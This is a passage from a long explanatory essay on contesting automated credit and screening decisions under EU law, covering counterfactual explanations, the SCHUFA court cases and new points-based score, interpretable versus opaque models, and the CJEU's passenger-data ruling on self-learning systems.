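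The German example shows what can happen, but not how often it happens. Freiesleben and colleagues searched all the refused applicants for the closest counterfactual, and they let the tree grow without limit so that it would overfit, that is, fit chance patterns in the old data. The tree was right in 68% of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right in about 70%.

### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

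Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: wrong feature values, disagreement between equally good models, and relevant facts that the model never considered. The stray missed payment is a wrong feature value, the simplest case. If the model is sound and the corrected file gives 34 points instead of 19, the refusal was epistemically wrong. The lender could reject this conclusion only by doubting its own model.

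The applicant needs to see every value the lender used, including those it obtained from databases. Freiesleben and colleagues would add "what-if" access, a limited number of chances to enter other values and see the result. This would show whether an error made any difference, but it would also reveal a simple model quickly. If the lender returned the points total each time, four well-chosen queries would reveal the entire three-feature formula, but far less of a network with 15,301 parameters.

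*Predictive multiplicity* is the disagreement between equally good models about the same person. Building a model involves choices that the data do not settle, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose a lender repeats the process 100 times with equally defensible choices, and 30 of the resulting models approve the applicant while 70 refuse. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong about this person. If refusal is correct, 30 are. So at least 30% are wrong either way, which is the general result:

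$$\Pr(\hat d \neq d) \ \ge\ \min\{\Pr(\hat d = 1),\ \Pr(\hat d = 0)\}$$

The 30% is the share of models that would not have refused, not the chance that this particular refusal is wrong. A refusal that 70 of 100 models produce might well be right. The split does show that arbitrary choices in the training could have decided the case, which seems a good reason for a human to review it but a weak one for automatic reversal. All 100 models could also agree on a wrong refusal, because they would all use the same false record of a missed payment.

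To provide this evidence, a lender would have to train many models and report how their decisions on the applicant's case split. The lender could keep the disagreement small by varying only trivial choices. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the models drawn at random from all plausible, high-performing ones, without regard to the applicant's features. They do not measure how often real credit models disagree.

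*Overruling evidence* is a fact outside the model's features that would change the decision. For example, a student accused of cheating can produce earlier drafts and handwritten notes, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. The original decision was correct given the features the model had, but a better-informed decision would differ. The company would have to accept such documents and give somebody the authority to act on them. It would also have to list the model's features so that people could tell which facts the model had missed.

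Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that an ideal decision-maker with more information makes no more normatively wrong decisions on average. As stated, the theorem holds only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and approves 200 people who each have a 92% chance. About 16 default. If new evidence splits the group into 100 people at 99% and 100 at 85%, the lender refuses the second group. It now makes about one bad loan and turns away about 85 people who would have repaid, so wrong decisions rise from about 16 to 86. The lender is still better off, because requiring 90% means treating one default as nine times as bad as one lost customer. On average, more information never increases that weighted cost, so the argument for hearing extra evidence still holds when errors are weighted this way.

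| Evidence | What the applicant could show | What the company would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong feature values | The same model approves the corrected file | All values used, with their sources, and a limited number of what-if queries |
| Predictive multiplicity | Equally good models disagree about this case | The share of randomly drawn alternative models that approve |
| Overruling evidence | A fact the model never considered changes the assessment | The list of features, a way to submit documents, and a person who can change the decision |

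According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all of this, but the legal support is uneven. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already entitles people to learn which of their data a company used. The right to express one's view in Article 22(3) is a good fit for overruling evidence. For predictive multiplicity, Freiesleben and colleagues rely on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and on Recital 71, which asks controllers to minimise the risk of errors but does not bind them. The judgment does not oblige a company to train alternative models. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge the cost and reply that a company that cannot enable people to contest a decision should perhaps not automate it.

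### Enough to make someone look again

Overturning a decision requires strong evidence, and in most procedures the applicant first has to get a review. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes evidence that is enough to overturn a decision from evidence that is enough to trigger an investigation, and adopts the lower standard. On this account, information supports contestation if it shows a serious possibility of error.

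By that standard, the applicant with the 38-mark counterfactual has a decent case. One of two nearly identical applications got the wrong decision, and the refusal may be the wrong one. Freiesleben and colleagues would answer that most models contain errors, so almost anyone could find a conflict by searching widely enough. Reviewers could deal with this by asking how close the other case is and how firmly the rule of thumb applies. It doesn't apply, for example, to a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old who are otherwise almost identical on paper, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a loan.

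Counterfactuals are much stronger evidence when the complaint is discrimination, a case Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. "If you had been a man, you would have had an interview" may be enough to contest a rejection, whether or not the model's prediction was accurate. The Finnish loan applicant who learned that his sex and mother tongue had counted against him had evidence of this kind. Other cases need more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who was rejected after personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his illness explained the result and had little bearing on the job.

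A company that gives just one counterfactual can easily leave out the important one. Changing only an applicant's race or only their sex might make no difference, while changing both would lead to an interview. With two protected characteristics there are three combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. Huang and Grote therefore think applicants should be able to rely on any counterfactual that shows an inadmissible dependence, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision.

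For errors in the data, they reach almost the same conclusion as Freiesleben and colleagues. For example, a bank might reject a woman's mortgage application because an out-of-date record shows debts that are too high for her income. A counterfactual that states the required debt-to-income ratio would alert her to the error, since she can calculate that she already meets it. A counterfactual about her savings would not reveal the error, and she cannot choose which counterfactual she gets. It is simpler and more reliable for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

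The most interesting example combines an explanation with overruling evidence. A hospital's model predicts that a man has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual shows that it would not have done so if he were not vegan. The link is reasonable, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern does not fit him. If he knows enough medicine to see the connection, the counterfactual helps him identify which fact to bring to the doctor, though it does not prove the prediction wrong.

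Huang and Grote propose two remedies for these gaps. People could put several questions of their own to the model, and case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could help them choose the questions. Letting people ask their own questions would prevent the company from showing only convenient counterfactuals, a practice they call "explanation hacking" after Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. But many queries can expose private data or allow someone to reconstruct the model, so the number of queries has to be limited. Huang and Grote also assume that no human took part in the decision. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, an employee often will have taken part, and the applicant would then need to know what that employee did with the score.

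### A "regulatory fiction"?

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues more broadly that technical explanations of credit scores create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally satisfy transparency rules and consumers learn nothing they can use. Developers built these methods for other developers. In his earlier experiments, lawyers did not know what to make of texts in which the software had highlighted the passages that mattered most for its classification. Tax lawyers also found the explanations unlike anything they normally worked with.

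Others have reached similar views in different ways. Chung, Chung and colleagues had already warned in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) that explainability rules could become a "box-ticking" exercise, because even the best methods often give misleading or incomplete explanations. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars several types of explanation in a questionnaire and then interviewed them. The scholars found shortcomings in the explanations' clarity, content and usefulness to people exercising their rights. *An Uninterpretable Right* traces the problem to a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning and calls explanation rights a reassuring but misleading response to it.

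Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber systematically reviewed the research meant to connect the two fields and found that most of it fails to do so, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) on the blog SmarterArticles. Their finding is a criticism of the scholarship rather than a test of explanations on rejected applicants, but it suggests that companies looking for legally sound methods will find little guidance in it.

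Górski wants companies to give a justification instead. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between reaching a conclusion and defending it. Judges are expected to set out the facts, the applicable rules and an argument that links them, not to report their brain activity. He argues that a bank should do the same for a refusal, and that it should not simply cite a score, just as a court may not simply cite its expert witness.

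This would make the letters much more readable, but it creates a serious risk that a well-argued justification will attribute a refusal to low income when the stray missed payment caused it. If a judge's reasons are unsound, a higher court can set the judgment aside on appeal. A bank's justification offers similar protection only if the refusal is also set aside when the stated reasons are unsound. Górski suggests that language models could one day draft these justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to limit false statements. That would make convincing letters easy to produce, whether or not they were faithful. The Court requires the company to explain what it actually applied, so a justification can supplement a faithful account but cannot replace it.

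The best defence of explanation methods is that they help developers more than applicants. Górski himself accepts that engineers use them to look for bugs and biases. In the German decision tree example, a refused applicant cannot tell from "Ask for 38 marks more and you will be approved" which decision was wrong, but a developer does not need to know. Either way, the model has learned something senseless about loan size and needs repair before anyone uses it. An error somewhere near the applicant's case is strong evidence of a fault in a model that will decide thousands of cases, even if it is weak evidence that this one refusal was wrong. Huang and Grote note, however, that other researchers see explanations as a sanity check and think that cleaner data and tests for unfamiliar cases often find faults more efficiently.

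The same method can therefore meet one legal duty and fail another. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) ranks methods by comparing the properties each one offers, such as faithfulness and robustness, with those each provision of the AI Act requires. The ranking leaves out how explanations are presented to end users, so a high rank is little evidence that a rejected applicant would understand the explanation.

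Someone would still have to run such checks on an applicant's behalf. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence and mediate when the two sides have opposing interests. Franke (2025), in a white paper on AI credit scoring for the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, proposes an intermediary institution between consumers and scoring companies, and suggests treating explanations as a public good. Such a body could test the system with real files and compare cases that no single applicant can see. If it held both the refused application for 1,344 marks and an approved one for 1,382, it could investigate which decision was the mistake.

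## The SCHUFA credit score: rebuilding a model so that it can be explained

A company can avoid many of the problems with post-hoc explanations by choosing a model that people can read directly. SCHUFA, a private company and Germany's dominant credit bureau, did this in March 2026. It has data on about 68 million people, and banks, phone companies, online shops and landlords check its scores before they sign a contract. For years SCHUFA kept its formula secret. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, had accepted the formula as a trade secret in a ruling that the law professor Jürgen Taeger discusses in the University of Oldenburg's *I don't know of any other country with such strict data protection*. A dispute over one small loan then made that position much harder to defend.

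### A refusal with two authors

In July 2018 someone applied for €5,000 from EasyCredit, a loan product of the German bank TeamBank. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%. Read as a chance of repayment, this means that about 14 in 100 such borrowers would default. TeamBank described the risk as "significantly increased to high" and declined the application. According to PPC Land, the applicant had no negative entries at SCHUFA and had kept up with a mortgage. When the applicant asked for reasons, SCHUFA listed the types of data it generally uses and refused to reveal the calculation. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse thought this answer was enough, so the applicant took the commissioner to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden.

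The court first had to decide who had made the decision, since SCHUFA had produced the score and TeamBank had refused the loan. The lawyer Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares the usual result to ping-pong, in which the bank blamed the score and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a probability. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have to explain anything.

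The Wiesbaden court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which paused CK's case until it had ruled on SCHUFA. In that ruling (Case C-634/21, 7 December 2023), the Court treated the score itself as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA therefore also needs one of Article 22's exceptions to produce such a score. Helbing points out in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* that a company's "legitimate interests", a common legal basis for processing data, are not one of these exceptions, though they can still justify a score that is not an automated decision.

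The central factual question is therefore how strongly a lender draws on a score. TeamBank argued that it also looked at income and existing debts, but the Wiesbaden court ruled on 19 November 2025 that its reliance on the score was sufficient. TeamBank requested the score for every application, and it used a scorecard built specially for EasyCredit because standard scores predicted too little about those customers.

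The court then set out what an individual explanation of the 85.96% score must contain. SCHUFA must name the categories of data it actually used, including any data about the neighbourhood, and rank them by their influence on the score. It must also explain why they help to predict repayment, how changes in the data would alter the score, and why 85.96% counts as a high risk. SCHUFA had said that EasyCredit customers default more often than others. That explains why scores on this scorecard are generally low, but not why this applicant got a low one.

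SCHUFA may keep the formula, the exact coefficients and the composition of its comparison groups secret. The judges saw little reason for further secrecy, partly because SCHUFA had announced in April 2025 that it would publish every criterion and point value of its next score. They ordered the Hessian commissioner to act against SCHUFA but did not specify which measures to take, and they allowed an appeal.

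### Four appeals won, one argument lost

The cases before the Federal Court of Justice involved different claimants, four people who had asked SCHUFA about their scores in 2023. Each had received a letter with their stored data and a table of the scores sent to companies in the previous year. The table gave a risk rating for each "data type", SCHUFA's term for a group of related data such as past payment defaults, recent credit activity or the length of the credit history. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden found this insufficient and ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including how it weighted the main criteria. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside those orders and sent the cases back.

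SCHUFA won because the Dresden judges had not established whether any company had relied on the scores in a decision that significantly affected the claimants. But in its written reasons, Germany's top civil court also rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected algorithm (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). If a score did decide whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each data type and how it weighed those ratings against each other.

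If a letter rates someone's payment history as low risk and their recent credit activity as high risk, the reader cannot tell whether the bad rating cancelled out the good one. An adequate letter might explain that three credit card applications within a year outweighed ten years without a default. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, the 2023 letters would not have been enough if the claimants turn out to be entitled to an explanation.

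The Dresden court must now examine each score separately and decide how far any right to an explanation extends. The claimants must also rewrite two requests that the Federal Court of Justice found too vague. They may get no explanation of their "base score", a percentage that SCHUFA calculated only for consumers. The Federal Court of Justice doubted that the GDPR right covers this score, which makes sense because no company received it, so it can hardly have determined a company's decision about a contract.

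Someone who cannot see how a bank made its decision would find it very difficult to prove that a score was decisive, so the court made this easier. The claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision followed at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive (dpa-AFX, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). Several appeal courts had demanded more. The Austrian man whose favourable judgment was overturned in June 2026 would probably still lose under this rule, because he could show a credit enquiry but not a refusal.

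At the hearing in June, the claimants' lawyer Axel Rinkler had argued that people should get an explanation early enough to correct mistakes before a bank turned them down, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesgerichtshof prüft Transparenz beim Schufa-Score*. Hubrig criticises the court for rejecting this and granting the explanation only after the damage is done. The delay matters less for errors in the stored data, because anyone can still request a copy and find somebody else's missed payment in it. But the copy does not show whether the model gives a factor unreasonable weight, and people would have to wait for a refusal to find that out.

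A new German law may close this gap. The act that implements the Consumer Credit Directive added Section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act, with effect from 20 November 2026. On request, credit bureaus must disclose all scores from the past twelve months, the data behind them and the most influential criteria, according to inSüdthüringen's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that this duty applies even if no contract was refused. Hubrig expects the new section to help little because she thinks it, too, applies only when the score is decisive, a question the courts have yet to settle.

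### Twelve criteria that add up

SCHUFA had meanwhile replaced the model. The old system used more than 250 criteria to produce separate scores for six industries. Over 100 of these criteria were partly hard to explain, according to a description quoted in slides by the academic Blasek (2025). The new score, in use since 17 March 2026, uses twelve criteria, including payment defaults, the age of the oldest bank contract, the age of the oldest credit card and the status of any loans. Each criterion adds points to a total between 100 and 999. The top class, "excellent", starts at 779, and anyone who would fall below 100 gets no score, according to dpa-AFX's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?*.

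The table shows two of the twelve criteria. The figures for payment defaults, which include debt collection and insolvency, come from Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Those for bank contracts come from SCHUFA's *Age of the oldest bank contract*.

| Criterion | Situation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None on record | 264 |
| | Just settled | 100 |
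| | Settled one year ago | 135 |
| | Settled two years ago | 152 |
| | Still unsettled | No score at all |
| Oldest bank contract | Less than three months old | 0 |
| | Three months | 3 |
| | One year | 12 |
| | Four years | 23 |
| | Ten years | 49 |
| | Twenty years or more | 69 |
| | No bank contract | 18 |

With all twelve tables and a free online account that shows their data, people can recompute their own score. For example, someone with 620 points might discover that SCHUFA has wrongly recorded a recently settled default. Without that entry, they would have 264 points for this criterion instead of 100, which would raise their total to 784 and move them into the top class. The correction adds 164 points whatever else is in the file, provided the false entry affects only this criterion. They can calculate this without choosing a comparison group or generating invented neighbours.

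People can also see results that look odd. Someone who opens their first bank account loses 18 points, and a year later they still have six fewer than before. SCHUFA's reason is that a person without an account cannot overdraw one. People may find that unconvincing, but they can now argue about it. Under the old system, hardly anyone outside SCHUFA could have known about such a rule.

The published tables do not show why the oldest bank contract is worth up to 69 points rather than 40. SCHUFA says that long experience with bank contracts is a sign of handling money responsibly, but it does not give the default rates behind each step on that page. Checking the numbers would require the old loan data and the choices SCHUFA made in fitting the model. Hubrig recounts that the public learned of some of this data only in July 2026, when the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*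 revealed that SCHUFA kept an archive of millions of outdated records to develop its models. SCHUFA had left these records out of the copies of their data that people received. It defended the archive as necessary for scientific work, and announced in October that it would disclose these records too.

A recomputed score also explains only part of a refusal. The lender sets its own threshold and may add its own income data, which SCHUFA does not have. The lender may also not have used the new score. Only about a quarter of the companies that bought industry scores had switched by March 2026, according to Huertas, and the old ones remain available until the end of 2028. An applicant may therefore correctly recompute a score of 784 points when the refusal was based on a different number, much as happened to CK in Austria. SCHUFA is adding the main criteria and an indicator of forecast quality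 to its information about the old scores, according to UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules* (2026), which summarises a *Der Spiegel* report.

Soon after the new score was launched, people began to complain about it. The federation of German consumer organisations collected cases from March to May 2026 for vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). Some people said that SCHUFA had answered specific questions with general remarks. One man wanted to correct the recorded age of his home address and learned that he would first have to pay for an official certificate. Another had more than €300,000 available and no debts, but a score of only 695. These cases are not evidence of how common such problems are, but they show that even with a readable formula, SCHUFA still needs staff to answer letters and correct records. They also show that a correctly calculated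 score can leave out the most important fact, such as how much money a person has.

### From points tables to boosting machines

SCHUFA's score is a points table, the oldest kind of interpretable model in lending. A developer usually makes one by dividing each feature, such as the age of a contract, into ranges, such as under three months or over twenty years, and fitting a weight for each range by computer. The developer then converts the weights to an arbitrary scale and rounds them. If 40 points double the odds of repayment, for example, a person who gains 40 points might go from odds of 9 to 1 (90%) to 18 to 1 (about 95%).

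Points tables belong to a larger family called additive models:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{repay})}{P(\text{default})} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, and each $f_j$ turns one feature into a contribution. The model is like the four-parameter example at the start if every $f_j$ is a straight line, and it is a points table if every $f_j$ is a staircase. Each $f_j$ can be any curve, and a person can read it from a graph. They can trace a result by looking up one value on each curve and adding these values to $\beta_0$.

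An *explainable boosting machine* is an additive model that learns its curves in many small steps. The program starts with the same prediction for everyone. It then takes a single feature, such as the age of the oldest bank contract, and looks for a few cut-off points that best separate people whose risk it has overestimated from those whose risk it has underestimated. It applies a small fraction of the resulting correction, moves on to the next feature, and cycles through all of them thousands of times. Since each step uses only one feature, all the corrections for that feature add up to one curve. Ordinary boosting also adds many small corrections, but each may depend on several features at once, so the result cannot be split into one readable curve per feature.

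A purely additive model cannot represent a joint deduction, such as the 6 extra points the lender deducts when an applicant has both a missed payment and a short time at an address. An explainable boosting machine can add a limited number of terms $f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$ for pairs of features. Each term is a small two-way table, and in this case only the cell where both conditions hold would contain a deduction.

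Even a model in this form becomes hard to read when it has too many features. Twelve features give twelve curves and 66 possible pairs, but 250 features give 31,125 possible pairs, more than anyone would read. Applicants also need to recognise what the features mean. Cutting the number of features from 250 to twelve probably helped SCHUFA's customers as much as calculating the score by adding points.

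### Does a readable model predict worse?

The best-known case for these models is a 2019 article by the American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If a post-hoc explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. Rudin also warns that a typing mistake in someone's criminal record can easily go unnoticed in a secret formula with more than a hundred inputs. A payment wrongly recorded as missed can go unnoticed in the same way.

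Rudin argues that, contrary to common belief, an accurate model need not be opaque. When data has meaningful features, she says, many different models usually predict about equally well, and a large group of good models is likely to include a simple one. The disagreement between equally good models, which makes an individual refusal look arbitrary, is therefore also a reason to choose a readable one. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well. A milder version would require companies that sell opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task. That seems reasonable for a regulator to ask, because the company, unlike an applicant, has the data.

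Tests on tabular data, meaning rows of cases and columns of features, mostly support her. In the 2019 paper on *InterpretML*, the software that introduced explainable boosting machines, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues compared them with XGBoost, a popular form of ordinary boosting, and with logistic regression, which treats each feature's effect as a straight line. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In predicting who has a high income, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.928, XGBoost 0.927 and logistic regression 0.907. In predicting which phone customers would leave, the scores were 0.852, 0.828 and 0.849, in the same order. But the method's own developers ran these tests, and they used only a handful of datasets.

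*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, a 2025 paper by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, reports a much larger comparison. It tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, with many settings for each and 68,500 runs in all, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But in *TabArena*, a benchmark from the same year with 51 datasets, the explainable boosting machine ranks behind the best boosted trees and neural networks. Rankings can make small differences look large, though even a small difference matters financially to a lender with millions of customers. These results suggest that an interpretable model often loses little or no accuracy, but a company has to measure the loss on its own data.

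There is little public evidence of that kind for the SCHUFA score. According to Huertas, SCHUFA says that the new score still predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this. SCHUFA also reports that 83% of consumers stay in the same score class, while 9% move up and 8% move down. Those figures show how far the two scores agree, but not which is right when they differ. If they hold for all 68 million people, more than five million have moved down, and only their later payments can show whether the lower class was justified.

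### Where readable models run into trouble

A points table is less informative than it looks when features tend to occur together. Suppose almost everyone with an old bank contract also has an old credit card. One model could award 60 points for the contract and none for the card, and another could award 30 for each. Both would give nearly everyone the same total and be about equally accurate. But someone with an old bank contract who never wanted a credit card would get 60 points from the first model and 30 from the second. The data hardly determine which model is right, so this person's score depends on which one the developer chooses. One person who complained to the consumer organisations objected to this kind of penalty for never having needed a credit card.

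The same problem can bring back a feature that the law forbids. SCHUFA says it does not use age as a criterion, according to the consumer guide by Biallo (2026), and section 37a now bans age from such scores. Yet a 22-year-old who got an account with an overdraft at 18 can have at most 23 of the 69 points for the oldest bank contract. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) lists address data as banned too, but notes that the wording leaves open whether this includes the age of a home address. The published points let people find a link like the one with age without testing thousands of files, but they do not show whether it is justified. A readable model can still make more mistakes about one group than another, as Amsterdam's did.

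SCHUFA long defended its secrecy by arguing that people could manipulate a fully transparent score, as dpa-AFX's *Schufa öffnet Blackbox* reports. The objection has some force for features that people can change without becoming more reliable. They may keep an unused credit card for twenty years or stay with an expensive bank, and if enough of them do so, the feature will become less predictive. Some complainants already felt that they had to choose contracts with their score in mind. But nobody can invent a twenty-year-old bank contract, and someone who improves their score by paying every bill is doing what lenders want. Choosing features carefully is a better remedy than secrecy. SCHUFA's new score, for instance, counts all credit enquiries within 28 days as one, so that comparing offers lowers the score less.

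Text and images are harder to model in an explainable way. A pixel has no meaning of its own, and the word "late" counts against an applicant in "I paid late" but not in "I never paid late", so a curve for each pixel or word would be easy to read but nearly useless. Developers can have a neural network turn a letter into a few features, such as "mentions a new job", and add those up in a points table, but the step that extracts the features is still opaque. Rudin points to image models that justify a classification by the image's similarity to parts of known examples. People can look at the examples, though the network still determines what counts as similar. Credit bureaus have little need for these methods, since their data already come in columns. A lender that wants to score applicants' letters or bank transactions would have a stronger argument for using an opaque model, but it would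 be much less able to explain its decisions to the people it refuses.

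## Air passenger screening and a Spanish subsidy program: fixed rules and learned rules

SCHUFA chose to make its score readable, but states that screen air passengers may not have that choice, because the Court of Justice (CJEU) has barred at least some kinds of machine learning from the task. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in Case C-817/19 arose when the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's law implementing the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive. The Court upheld the directive in June 2022, but only by reading it narrowly, and part of that reading limits how a screening program may reach its results.

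### How a booking becomes a match

A passenger name record is the data an airline holds about a booking, such as names, travel dates, contact details, payment and baggage. Airlines send these records to a national Passenger Information Unit for every flight into or out of the EU. By 2021, almost all Member States had extended the scheme to flights within the EU (Thönnes, 2021).

The unit's software compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects. It may also compare the record with "pre-determined criteria", meant to find people the police are not yet looking for. An employee must review each match before the unit passes it on.

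Such criteria could work as a points system, shown here with invented numbers. Paying in cash adds 3 points, booking less than a day before departure adds 2, returning within two days adds 2, and being a frequent flyer subtracts 2. The program flags anyone with at least 6 points, so it flags a traveller who pays cash for a last-minute short trip (7 points), but not a frequent flyer who does the same (5 points). The deduction matters legally because paragraph 200 of the judgment requires the criteria to cover exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. The criteria may never rest on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or health. Under paragraph 197, this also rules out neutrally worded criteria that put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage.

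### Five wrong matches in six

In paragraph 106, the Court cites European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, which show that human reviewers found at least five in six of the people the software flagged to be wrong matches. Without other information about a flagged traveller, the chance that the match was right is therefore at most one in six, or about 17%. The chance that the traveller had committed a crime may be even lower, since a match can survive review without any crime having occurred. The figures also combine database matches with criteria matches, so they do not show how often the criteria alone were wrong.

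A program with this error rate can still have high overall accuracy. Suppose that 100 out of a million passengers are smuggling drugs, and that a program flags 80 of them along with 0.04% of everyone else. About 400 of the 480 people it flags, or five in six, are innocent. The program is still right about more than 99.9% of passengers, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right about even more.

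The Court held in paragraphs 123 and 124 that this error rate did not make the screening unsuitable for its purpose. Screening had already identified passengers who presented a risk, and the judges thought the errors tolerable as long as the human review worked properly. How convincing this is depends on what happens to the other five travellers. They suffer little harm if an official deletes the wrong match after reading the booking, but much more if a border guard takes them aside for questioning.

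### What the Court ruled out

In paragraph 194, the Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out the use of "artificial intelligence technology in self-learning systems ('machine learning')". It described these systems as able to change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. The Court took this point from its Advocate General, who advises it before judgment.

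Paragraph 195 adds that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, the individual review and the monitoring of lawfulness may become pointless. The traveller may also lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, because they could not challenge the result as discriminatory.

The argument about the remedy is stronger than the argument about review, which is somewhat overstated. A reviewer who sees only a score of 0.93 can still look at the booking, find nothing suspicious and clear the traveller. But neither the reviewer nor the traveller's lawyer can tell whether the program picked this person for a forbidden reason.

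The Court also specified who must be able to see what:

| Who | What they must be able to see or understand |
|---|---|
| The traveller, before going to court | How the criteria and the program work, though not necessarily the criteria themselves (paragraph 210) |
| The court | All the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the program (paragraph 211) |
| The traveller, in court | The same as the court, except where state security is under threat (paragraph 211) |
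| The unit's data protection officer | All data the unit processes, and the criteria and databases it uses (paragraph 212) |

In court, a traveller can normally see more than CK could demand from Dun & Bradstreet, because CK's right to an explanation did not include the formula itself.

### Models that keep learning and models that have stopped

Machine learning systems are usually not self-learning, although the Court put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if they were the same thing. Developers typically fit a model to old data, fix its parameters and install the result. This frozen model gives the same record the same score until somebody replaces it. A continuously learning model adjusts its parameters while in use.

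The points system would become a continuous learner if the program updated its weights after every review:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + 0.12 \times (y - p)$$

Here $w$ is the weight, in points, of a feature present in the match, and $y$ is 1 if the reviewer confirms the match and 0 if they dismiss it. For simplicity, the expected chance of confirmation, $p$, stays at one in six. Each confirmed match involving cash raises the weight of cash by 0.1, and each dismissed one lowers it by 0.02. Suppose reviewers confirm 20 of the next 60 such matches, twice as many as expected. The weight of cash rises from 3 to 4.2. If the other weights stay the same, someone who pays cash and books late now has 6.2 points instead of 5, and the program flags them.

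No official decided that those two facts should be enough. The reviewers judged individual travellers, but none of them judged the weight the program gave those facts. Paragraph 194 seems aimed at this situation. A traveller flagged in March who sues in September could also lack evidence, because the formula would have changed by then and the unit may not have saved the March version. The program learns only from the people it flags, so it gets no data on the smugglers it misses.

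Yet anyone could read this model at any moment. Whether a model keeps changing and whether it is opaque are separate matters:

| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | A points system that officials have approved: permitted | A neural network trained last year: disputed |
| Keeps learning | A points system that changes its own weights: barred by paragraph 194 unless a person reviews the changes | A neural network that retrains itself on new matches: barred by paragraph 194, and open to the objection in paragraph 195 |

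A government could defend the frozen network by pointing to the Court's wording. The network's parameters (15,301 in the example described earlier) are fixed before the traveller books, and none changes without human involvement. On this reading, the Court barred only systems that are actually "capable of modifying without human intervention or review" their own criteria. But the phrase can also be read as describing what the judges thought all machine learning does, in which case the ban would cover trained models in general.

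The rest of the judgment makes the frozen network hard to defend. An official could approve it after looking at its hit rate, but could not read its criteria or confirm that they include exonerating circumstances. Testing it for indirect discrimination would also be difficult, because the directive prohibits processing passenger records that reveal race, religion or health, so the unit would lack the data to compare those groups. A judge who asked for the criteria would receive 15,301 numbers. The government could add post-hoc explanations, but these can contradict each other, and paragraph 195 is about why the program actually produced the match.

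A frozen opaque model would therefore probably fail because it is opaque, not because a computer learned it. By the same logic, a unit could let a computer derive a points table from old cases, as long as officials checked every weight before using the table.

Commentators have read the passage in different ways. *Court ruling on passenger data*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, reads it broadly, as barring any black-box machine learning from assigning risk values to passengers. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes it as a limit on using self-learning algorithms to *develop* the criteria. That limit could affect even a frozen model if such an algorithm had produced it. Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the ban's exact scope debatable and finds only the Court's insistence on meaningful human intervention clear.

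No later judgment of the Court appears to have settled the question. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, returned to the ruling in March 2025. Its *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025) lists the ruling's most relevant requirements. The list covers purposes, types of crime, flights and storage periods, but not self-learning. Paragraph 194 has little direct force outside passenger screening, because it interprets one word in one directive. The argument about Article 47 could apply more widely, since other people whose rights under EU law are at stake also need an effective remedy.

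### BOSCO: a program that applies a decree

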